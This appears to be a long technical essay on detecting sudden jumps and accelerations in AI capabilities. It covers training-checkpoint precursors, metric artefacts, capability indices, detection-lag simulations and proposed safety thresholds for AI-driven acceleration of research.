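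The bare precursor also failed in a trap language designed to make it fail. In this language, the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. Howe trained 10 blocked runs on it, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all 10. In natural language, too, the next word usually depends on more than the current one, so the trap language is probably closer to real training than the original language was.

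Howe solved this by requiring both the precursor and the early rise in copying at the same evaluation. This combined rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and had a median lead of 1,900 steps in the 10 runs where the ability formed. With the appropriate rule for each language, none of the study's 33 blocked runs set off an alarm. This is encouraging, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still give no alarms in 33 blocked runs about one time in twenty.

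Howe's experiments on grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data, give another reason for caution. The forecaster that best controlled false alarms had a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but this lead collapsed when Howe changed the training in ways that shifted the timing of grokking.

Some other abilities also have precursors. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an earlier type of language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, and its accuracy on a grammar test rose sharply soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern throughout training, grammar accuracy did not rise in this way. This showed that the precursor was necessary for the ability, which timing alone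 couldn't have shown. But someone has to know what to look for, and most abilities have no known precursor.

### When the rise falls between two checkpoints

Howe's small models could be tested frequently, but public checkpoints are much further apart. Pythia, a family of open language models, has 154 checkpoints per run. Its developers saved the initial weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*).

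Howe found that the induction jump occurred between steps 512 and 1,000, when the copy advantage rose from 0.02 to 9.7 nats.

No filter can recover the shape of this rise from the two scores, because they would be the same whether the model learned to copy within 10 steps or improved steadily over all 488. The shape of any curve a filter produced between them would come entirely from the filter's assumptions.

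The earlier scores don't help predict the jump either. They are close to zero, so a constant-velocity filter forecasts a score close to zero for step 1,000, whatever its gains, and so does an acceleration-aware filter. The alarm therefore can't trigger until step 1,000, and the jump may have happened almost 500 steps earlier.

Measuring the previous-token score at step 512 would have helped, because it was already 0.37, well above Howe's threshold of 0.10. Howe also found that the precursor appeared before the ability in two generations of OLMo models. In OLMo 2, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens and the ability was absent, but the next available checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens. This confirms that the precursor came first, but its lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

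All five Pythia runs that Howe examined showed the jump between the same two checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000. Howe takes this as support for the idea that training settings determine the timing, but checkpoints this far apart would also hide differences between the runs. Step 1,000 is almost twice step 512, while the latest jump among Howe's 30 small models came only 1.31 times as late as the earliest. Even 30 Pythia runs with that much variation could all have jumped between those two checkpoints.

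Other abilities take longer to appear. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on subject–verb agreement. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The rise spans five intervals between saved checkpoints, with an average gain of about 8 points per interval, so a filter has several measurements to follow as accuracy improves.

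The average may also hide smaller jumps. Bayazit and colleagues saw signs that the model learned some kinds of agreement before others. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same copying task could become solvable at different times. If a benchmark contains hundreds of questions that a model learns at different times, its total score can rise smoothly even if the model learns each question abruptly.

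### Dating a jump afterwards

Researchers can use data from the whole training run to find out when a jump began. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits three connected straight lines to each curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. It dates the start of the jump to the point where the first two lines meet.

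Chen and colleagues instead looked for the largest change of slope. For each time t, they compared the gain over the next Δ steps with the gain over the previous Δ steps:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score. The date is the t with the largest value. With one checkpoint as Δ, this is the same quantity as d in the method for measuring noise between checkpoints, so noise affects it strongly. If the evaluation noise is 2 points, d has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. In a 50-checkpoint run, noise alone would typically produce a largest value of about 11 points, so this method would date a 20-point jump well but would usually miss a 5-point one.

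*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses a form of cumulative-sum test that works on a completed run. The test tries splitting the run at every possible checkpoint and chooses the split with the largest difference between the average scores before and after it. The residual-based cumulative sum, by contrast, uses only the scores up to the current checkpoint.

The table shows the dates for a constructed curve of twelve checkpoints: five at 0, then 4, 16, and five at 20. The midpoint method, which Baherwani and colleagues used for Pythia, dates the ability to the point halfway between the last checkpoint without it and the first with it.

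| Method | Date (checkpoint number) | Later scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three straight lines | 5.7 | The rise and part of the plateau |
| Largest change of slope | 6 | One Δ later for each value, and the rest of the run to know which is largest |
| Largest difference in averages | 6 | The whole run |
| Midpoint, with the ability present above a score of 10 | 6.5 | None after the first success, if the ability persists |

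All four methods agree to within one checkpoint because the curve is flat before and after the jump. Methods can disagree much more on real curves. Manna and colleagues trained a model for 30,800 steps and dated when it began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For the sentence types where the model ended up preferring the grammatical version, the cumulative-sum method gave dates ranging from step 350 to step 30,000. A second method, which also divides the completed curve into segments but measures the fit differently, put all of these changes between steps 3,450 and 9,750. For one type of grammatical agreement, the cumulative-sum method gave step 24,000 and the second method gave step 4,900.

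The cumulative-sum formula probably accounts for some of this. If scores rose steadily without noise, the difference between the averages before and after a split would be the same wherever you split the run, so when there is noise, it determines the date. Noise affects the difference most near the ends, where one of the averages contains only a few scores. In a 40-checkpoint run, the difference is more than twice as noisy for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle. The usual version of the test gives less weight to splits near the ends, but Manna and colleagues only excluded a small fraction of checkpoints there.

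For a live alarm, a fixed threshold is more practical. Howe's rule needs only one evaluation after the first crossing to confirm it. An earlier version set the threshold at half of each run's highest score, which can't be known until the run is over. That version failed when one unusually high score late in training raised the threshold.

Some dates can be predicted before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after roughly

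573,800/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

steps, where B is the number of text sequences per step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. The formula fits 35 models well on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't precise. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about step 390, and Howe's scores show that the induction heads had barely begun to form by step 512.

### Jumps created by the scoring rule

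A score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a correct answer requires L independent steps to all succeed, each with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p^L.

On a ten-step task, per-step success rates of 80%, 90% and 95% give whole-task success rates of 11%, 35% and 60%. In the table, the per-step rate rises by 5 points per checkpoint. The last two columns give results for a constant-velocity filter (α = 0.5) that tracks the whole-task score. The filter started when the per-step rate was 50%, and the scores contain no noise.

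| Success per step | All ten steps correct | Filter's estimate | Lag in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 2.8 |
| 85% | 19.7% | 14.8% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 26.7% | 8.2 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 46.5% | 13.3 |

The lag keeps growing even though the model is improving at a constant rate per step. An alarm set for 2 points of evaluation noise goes off when the whole-task score reaches 19.7%. A filter on the per-step rate would show a steady slope and no anomaly.

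A small test set makes the rise look even more sudden. At a per-step rate of 60%, the model solves the whole task 0.6% of the time. It would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time, so the early improvement would often go undetected.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent were measured by either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

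These tests compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't directly show what happens between checkpoints of one run. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is untrue. If a question's ten steps are either all easy or all hard, the model will solve more whole tasks than p^L predicts.

Some jumps during training remain even under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) both began to improve at about the same point as accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that BERT's sudden changes persisted under continuous scores.

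Even a continuous score can exaggerate a change. A token's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises, so a steady fall in loss from 4 nats to 3, 2 and 1 raises the probability from 2% to 5%, 14% and 37%. A sharp rise in probability is therefore weaker evidence of a jump than a sharp fall in loss. Howe's Pythia result is less vulnerable to this exaggeration, because the copy advantage is measured on the loss scale and still rose by almost 10 nats between neighbouring checkpoints.

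### The same ability at different times

The strongest recent evidence for real jumps comes from training the same model many times with different random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a preprint revised in February 2026, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others mostly failing.

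The researchers repeated the comparison with a continuous score based on the loss of the worst-predicted token in each answer. The two groups remained, which suggests that the scoring rule did not create the gap.

This explains how one series of models can show a jump while the average improves smoothly. The share of successful runs grows gradually with model size. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a jump when a success follows a failure, and a smooth trend when neighbouring sizes both succeed or both fail.

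Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some models stayed near 0% on the test and others reached 25% or more. The two groups were also visible in the loss. But random guessing gives 25%, so most of this gap reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the right format. Resetting part of a trained model is also only a substitute for training one from scratch.

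Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models could complete a repeated string, using real training runs with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. When models learned the task varied widely between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

They also tested whether something inside the models had changed. They inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The scoring rule can't explain this recovery, because it was the same before and after the intervention. However, the tasks were very simple, and the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same example.

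The timing of Howe's induction jumps varied by a factor of only 1.31 across seeds, and Aoyama and colleagues also found little variation when they repeated six training set-ups with three seeds each. String completion in Pythia was much less predictable, so a developer can't assume that one ability's timing will be as regular as another's.

### Choosing a score to filter

If the scoring rule creates the jump, the developer should filter the smoother score. In the ten-step example, suppose the per-step rate has just reached 80%. A filter that has learned its slope of 5 points per checkpoint forecasts 95% three checkpoints later, which converts to 60% on the whole task. The same filter applied to the whole-task score forecasts only 14%, so it gives no warning of the jump. Since the steps may not be independent, the developer should first check the conversion against whole-task scores from earlier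 checkpoints.

If the model changes abruptly, the smoother score will jump too. It may improve slightly beforehand, but Howe's results suggest that these small improvements don't always indicate when the jump will come. The developer therefore still needs an alarm followed by a quick correction, or an internal precursor if one is known.

Rescoring the saved answers or retesting the old checkpoints with a continuous score is the easiest way to find out which case applies. If the new score rises gradually, filtering it solves much of the problem. If the rise still falls between two checkpoints, only more closely spaced checkpoints can show how quickly it happened.

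Averaging over seeds doesn't help to forecast an individual run. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, with a different run jumping at each of ten consecutive checkpoints, the average rises by 10 points per checkpoint, and a constant-velocity filter can follow it without lag. But no single run improves by 10 points, so a filter that predicted a 10-point gain for one run would be wrong at every checkpoint.

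The ten runs are more useful for estimating the chance of a jump. A new run would have a 1 in 10 chance of jumping at the first of those checkpoints. If it hadn't jumped before the sixth, the chance there would be 1 in 5. A developer who runs an ordinary model and a jump model in parallel could use these figures instead of a constant 2%. But this requires several runs with the same settings, and Howe points out that developers of the largest models usually have only one.

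## Simulations of how late a change is detected

Most people outside an AI company never see scores from its training checkpoints. They can test only the models it releases, so they have to detect a change of pace from those models' scores.

A series of scores from successive model releases has far fewer points than one from training checkpoints. If a company releases a better model every three months, it takes four and a half years to produce the nineteen scores that a constant-velocity filter with α = 0.2 needs before its gain settles. The release dates are also irregular, and much of the scatter around the trend comes from real differences between models rather than evaluation noise, so retesting can't reduce it.

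A single benchmark also rarely lasts long enough, because most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). After that, nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, and the curve goes flat even if progress is speeding up.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A capability index gives each model one score, estimated jointly from many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues assume that

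expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty))),

where s is a slope that belongs to the benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks both have s = 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. The formula puts the model 10 points above the first difficulty and 10 points below the second, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. If a second model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a third scores 50% on the harder one, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though those two models have no benchmark in common.

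Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance. Ho and colleagues used least squares to estimate them together with the capabilities, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about seven scores per model, and the method works only because many models were scored on the same benchmarks. The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

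Epoch AI, which did much of this research, maintains the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scale now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a Bayesian fit gives every other model a 90% credible interval.

A benchmark's slope determines how precisely its scores measure capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Near 50%, an error of 2 percentage points therefore shifts the capability estimate by 0.4 index points on ARC-AGI and by 1 point on WeirdML.

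Two features of the index matter when running a filter on it. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so a model tested in more settings has more chances of a lucky result. And because the fit is joint, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value can shift when new results for other models arrive. The published history is therefore closer to the output of a smoother than of a filter. To find out whether an alarm would have sounded in a given month, you would have to refit the index using only the scores available by then.

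### Detecting a doubling of pace

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their index would reveal an acceleration. In the simulation, capability rises at a constant rate until, for example, the start of 2027, and then N times as fast. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old pace. They based that pace on their estimate of 0.55 units per year for frontier models, those that set a new record when released. This is roughly 13 points per year on the current index, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales.

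In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, and their capabilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The simulation calculates each model's scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and keeps those between 5% and 95%. This amount of data is realistic for the industry as a whole, since the real data also contain about 60 models per year and seven scores per model, but it is far more than a single company would have.

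The researchers then fitted the index to the simulated scores without using the known capabilities. They selected the frontier models and fitted two connected straight lines to them, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier slope exceeded a threshold.

This procedure detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was at its ordinary level and every model accelerated. It took about three months in the plotted example. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half to four times the ordinary level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did (a tenth, according to the paper's appendix).

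The researchers also ran the procedure on data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 10% chance of a real acceleration and the procedure always caught one, a detection would raise that chance to only 23% at the average false-positive rate, and to 44% at the lowest.

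The three-month delay is therefore not a fair estimate of how long a trustworthy detection takes. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but lengthen the delay. Ho and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate for each noise level, so we can't tell which rate goes with the three-month figure. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and they suggest that established methods for sequential testing might do better.

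The researchers don't state the threshold they used in the simulations, but they required a ratio of 2 on real data. With that threshold, the estimated ratio for a true doubling would fall just short about half the time, however much data had accumulated.

The simulation also changes the slope abruptly, at a single breakpoint. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, an article that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual. The published formula adds scatter only before the breakpoint. If the code does the same, the new slope is easier to measure than it would be in real data.

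### Why a larger acceleration was not much easier to detect

The size of the acceleration made little difference to how soon it was detected, even between a doubling and an eightfold increase. Ho and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. A simplified calculation suggests some likely reasons.

Suppose companies release 20 frontier models per year, their capabilities scatter by 0.05 units, and we know the old trend and the date of the change exactly. After T years, the standard error of the extra slope is about

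0.05 × √(3/(20T³)).

The error falls quickly with time because a longer period contains more models and spreads them further apart. The table shows when the extra slope reaches three standard errors.

| New pace | Extra progress per year (units) | Time needed | New frontier models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.55 | 2.7 months | 4 |
| 4 times | 1.65 | 1.3 months | 2 |
| 8 times | 3.85 | 0.7 months | 1 |

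The extra slope in the last row is seven times that in the first, but the time needed is only 3.7 times shorter. A real procedure couldn't achieve the shorter times, because it has to estimate both the new slope and the breakpoint, and one or two models aren't enough for that. If it needs at least three models, which take 1.8 months to accumulate, the delays become 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8 months, so an eightfold acceleration is detected less than a month sooner than a doubling.

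The simulated benchmarks may also delay detection of the largest acceleration. At eight times the old pace, models make two years of ordinary progress in three months, while the benchmarks get harder at the old pace. More scores then exceed 95%, and the simulation discards them. This could explain why the procedure detected a fourfold acceleration slightly sooner than an eightfold one. False alarms would further narrow the differences in detection time, since noise can trigger an alarm just as early whatever the size of the acceleration.

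The same calculation predicts that eight times as much noise makes detection take four times as long, close to the simulated 4.1. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because requiring a minimum number of models should also weaken the effect of noise.

### Delays when evaluators leave out the hardest tasks

Ho and colleagues' simulation has a steady supply of suitable benchmarks. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) examines what happens if evaluators can't afford them. In Bova's simulation, capability grows at a steady pace, and evaluators must detect when it crosses a fixed danger threshold.

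*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) defines three ways monitoring can fail. Bias is the average estimate minus the true capability. A missed crossing occurs when a capability crosses a threshold and the tests never detect it. The expected lag is the average delay before the tests detect a crossing. Because it counts only detected crossings, it has to be read alongside the share that are missed. If the tests detect the crossing after three months in four of ten simulated runs and never detect it in the other six, the expected lag is still only three months.

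Bova's 2025 simulation uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. Bova assumes that time horizons double every seven months and simulates a new AI model every three months from 2025 to 2030. He also assumes that the curve always has the same steepness, although he found that it varied considerably in the data.

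The cost of testing comes from the same data, in which tasks that take people twice as long cost about twice as much to run. A complete evaluation covers tasks that the model solves between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget is too small for this, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

Bova compared two estimators, METR's logistic fit and a weighted score meant to resemble ordinary practice. The score adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels. The danger threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 290 hours, and the weighted score has an equivalent threshold.

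The logistic estimator showed no lag, even with large budget cuts. Its chance of detection rose steeply just as the model reached the threshold. The weighted score worked well only with nearly a full budget. As the budget shrank, detection came later and became more likely not to happen before 2030. Bova shows the size of these lags only in graphs, but a constructed example can illustrate how they arise.

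Suppose a model has just reached the threshold, and a complete evaluation spans eight doublings of task length, from 18 to 4,660 hours. Each level's weight is the base-2 logarithm of its task length in seconds. The last column shows how much later the weighted score reaches its threshold when there is no noise.

| Budget | Longest tasks tested | Success rate on them | Delay of the weighted score |
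|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,660 hours | 10% | none |
| 50% | 2,340 hours | 16% | 4 months |
| 10% | 480 hours | 40% | 3 years |

Because the cost doubles with each level, halving the budget removes only the top level. Even a tenth of the budget covers tasks on both sides of the 50% point, so the logistic curve can still locate it. The weighted score, however, loses all the points the model would have earned on the missing tasks, and a model has to become much more capable to make up for them on the easier ones.

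This is a good reason to record how difficult each task is, as the capability index also does for whole benchmarks. But the finding of no lag is probably too optimistic, because Bova's simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve the logistic estimator assumes, and real ones may not. METR acknowledges in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that its curve has too few parameters to fit the easy and hard ends separately. A model that improves on hard tasks can therefore get a lower estimate of the task length it completes 80% of the time.

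Such choices also affect results more when few hard tasks remain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. At Bova's assumed pace, 20% is about two months of progress.

The simulation's end date also limits the results. If the time horizon was about an hour at the start of 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would take almost five years to reach 290 hours. The simulation would end soon after that crossing, so it would count a three-year delay as a missed crossing and record only short lags.

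### A fivefold rate as a safety threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose using the index to decide when AI is dangerously speeding up its own development. They wanted one rule that would fit the published safety policies of three companies. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to automated research. Google DeepMind's is a substantial acceleration, which the company does not quantify.

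To reconcile the first two, Anterola and colleagues compare progress beyond the usual trend. A year at twice the usual pace gives one extra year of progress. Five times the usual pace gives four extra months of progress every month, so it also reaches one extra year after three months.

Their rule compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

rate = (new index score − earlier index score)/(time between the releases).

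The model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the company's baseline and the releases are at least three months apart. If the previous model came out less than three months earlier, the rate is calculated from an older model instead. The baseline is the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points per year.

The proposal refers to progress that is five times faster for at least three months, but its formula uses only two scores, so it can't distinguish sustained progress from a single jump. Suppose two companies each have a baseline of 16 points per year, and each releases a model with a one-time jump of 16 points above its usual trend. Company A's previous frontier model is three months old. Company B released one a month ago and another five months ago.

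| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain since the previous model | 20 points in 3 months | 17.3 points in 1 month |
| Rate since the previous model | 5 times baseline | 13 times baseline |
| Gain that the rule counts | 20 points in 3 months | 22.7 points in 5 months |
| Rate that the rule counts | 5 times baseline | 3.4 times baseline |
| Crosses the threshold | Yes | No |

Company A crosses the threshold even if its pace returns to normal the next day. Company B has made the same jump, but the rule averages it over five months. For a jump worth one year of ordinary progress, the counted rate is (1 + 12/m) times the baseline, where m is the number of months between the two releases. Company B could still cross the threshold with its next model, but only if it released that model exactly two months later. An earlier release would still be compared with the five-month-old model or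 an older one, and with a later release the jump would be averaged over too many months.

The same effect appears with real models. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Claude Mythos Preview improved at 3.29 times the baseline rate since the previous frontier model, but at 2.66 times over the shortest comparison of at least three months, and both figures are well below five.

Although the minimum window causes this dilution, it also prevents many false alarms. Suppose each index score has an error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the same as the scatter in Ho and colleagues' simulation. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For models released a week apart, the resulting error in the estimated rate is 5.5 times the baseline rate, so noise alone could easily cross the threshold. The error falls to 1.3 times the baseline rate for models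 released one month apart, and to 0.4 times for models released three months apart.

The window also delays the detection of a real, lasting acceleration. If a company releases a model every three months and its pace rises to five times baseline one month after a release, the average pace measured at the next release is only 3.7 times baseline. The average crosses the threshold at the following release, five months after the change, when the company has already made 25 months' worth of progress at the baseline pace.

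A company that works at four times baseline for years would never cross the proposed rule's threshold, but it would clearly meet the numerical part of Anthropic's condition, since it would make four years of progress in one. The two conditions are therefore equivalent only in the extra progress they require at the threshold, and the proposed rule is better at catching short bursts than long, moderate accelerations.

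Anterola and colleagues mention other sources of delay. A company could postpone a release to keep its measured rate down, so the researchers would prefer to use the date when a model first became available internally, and they suggest external audits may be needed. The measured gain also comes from work done before the new model existed, so if that model speeds up research, the effect will appear only in its successors.

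The baseline period stays fixed because a baseline updated with every release would rise during a gradual acceleration, and the rate of progress might never exceed it by a factor of five. The choice of period still matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024, and a baseline that includes the faster period makes the threshold harder to cross.

The rule doesn't establish whether AI caused the faster progress, which could also come from more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI-research benchmarks and spending on computation changed at the same time, but they argue that unusually fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause. On that view, a jump like Company A's is a reasonable trigger even if it never recurs. A regulator who cared only about a lasting change in pace could require a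 fivefold rate in two consecutive windows, which would delay detection by at least three more months.

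## Reasoning models: a jump, a steeper trend or a curve

The best-known possible change in the pace of progress across released models came in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. If reasoning brought a one-time gain, a forecaster should return to the old rate of progress afterwards. If it made progress permanently faster, the forecaster should use the new rate. If progress is continuously accelerating, any fixed rate will soon be too low.

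### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. Two were its capability index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another allowed the line to bend once, and a third, the reasoning split, gave reasoning models and other models separate lines. The remaining five bent upwards continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

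A flexible curve can fit past data well but predict later data poorly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the errors on later data, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated. It decided in advance that the main criterion would be the error over the six months after the cutoff.

The single straight line did clearly worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. The reasoning split did best across those three. It gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope about two to three times as steep as that of other models.

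That ranking is fragile. Epoch AI checked it by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the versions with daily values. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. On each individual measure, several of the continuously accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve matters a lot for long forecasts, because under the reasoning split, METR's time horizon has had a constant doubling time since reasoning models appeared, while under an exponential fitted to the logarithm, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

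The test also gives the reasoning split some benefit of hindsight. The fitted numbers came only from data before each cutoff, but the choice to give reasoning models their own line drew on later knowledge. For the three accelerating measures, the first cutoffs were in January, June and September 2024. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

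WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also fits a single curve well to data from June 2023 to February 2026, but it uses the same benchmark, so it isn't independent support.

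The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

### The first few releases after a change

When o1-preview came out, a filter could not have helped distinguish a jump from a steeper trend. In this constructed example, a new frontier model appears every three months, and each release has long gained 2 index points. The next model then either brings a one-off extra gain of 3 points or starts a permanently faster pace of 5 points per release. The table shows how a constant-velocity filter with α = 0.5 responds to noise-free scores in each case.

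| Release after the change | Jump: residual | Jump: estimated slope | Slope change: residual | Slope change: estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The first row is the same in both cases because the filter receives the same score. The filter raises its slope estimate by 0.5 points per release, which is wrong for the jump and much too little for the slope change.

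With a scatter of 1.2 points around the trend, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The second release separates the two cases by less than two standard deviations. After the third release, the combined evidence separates them by about three, but by then the forecaster has waited six months. The same problem arises if a jump and a slope change occur together, as in Epoch AI's best fit. If both have the sizes in the example, the first residual is 6 points, the same as a 6-point jump alone would produce.

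### The date of the bend

Epoch AI's split puts the change at the first reasoning model. An informal re-analysis of METR's data put it several months earlier. It fitted two connected straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizons of record-setting models. This beat a single line even under a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The analyst then removed a random 20% of the models and repeated the fit several thousand times, which gave this distribution for the date where the lines meet:

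| Percentile | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | Start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | Late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | 11 May 2024 |

The middle half of the estimated dates spans less than three months, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile spans sixteen. A gap in the data explains the cluster in spring 2024. The list of record-setting models in Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) has no entries between a GPT-4 update in November 2023 and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Most of the estimated dates fall in this gap, where there are no scores to show when the slope changed.

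Removing 20% of the models also understates the uncertainty, because any two subsamples share most of their data. For a well-behaved estimate, the standard error is about twice the spread across such subsamples, but a breakpoint is less well behaved, so this rule may not hold for it.

Taken at face value, these dates rule out o1-preview as the cause, since at least 95% of them fall four months or more before its release. The analyst also noted that several models without reasoning training were already on the faster line. But the method assumes that the two lines connect, so it can't represent a jump. If there was one, the fitted line would have to bend before it.

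Suppose progress ran at b points a year, then jumped by J points and continued at k times the old pace. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one

J/((k − 1)b)

years before the jump. If the jump was worth half a year of old progress and the pace then became 2.5 times as fast, the lines meet 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 years, or four months, too early. A real change on 12 September 2024 would then look like a bend in mid-May, close to most of the estimates. The half-year jump is an assumption, but it shows that a bend in spring doesn't exclude a cause in autumn.

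The few models from mid-2024 without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could settle this. If reasoning caused the whole change, they should lie on the old trend line. That is hard to test with so few models and such uncertain time horizons. Developers may also have begun to use more reinforcement learning on programming before they released any reasoning model, in which case both dates would be partly right.

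Other ways of dividing the data give other dates for the speed-up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

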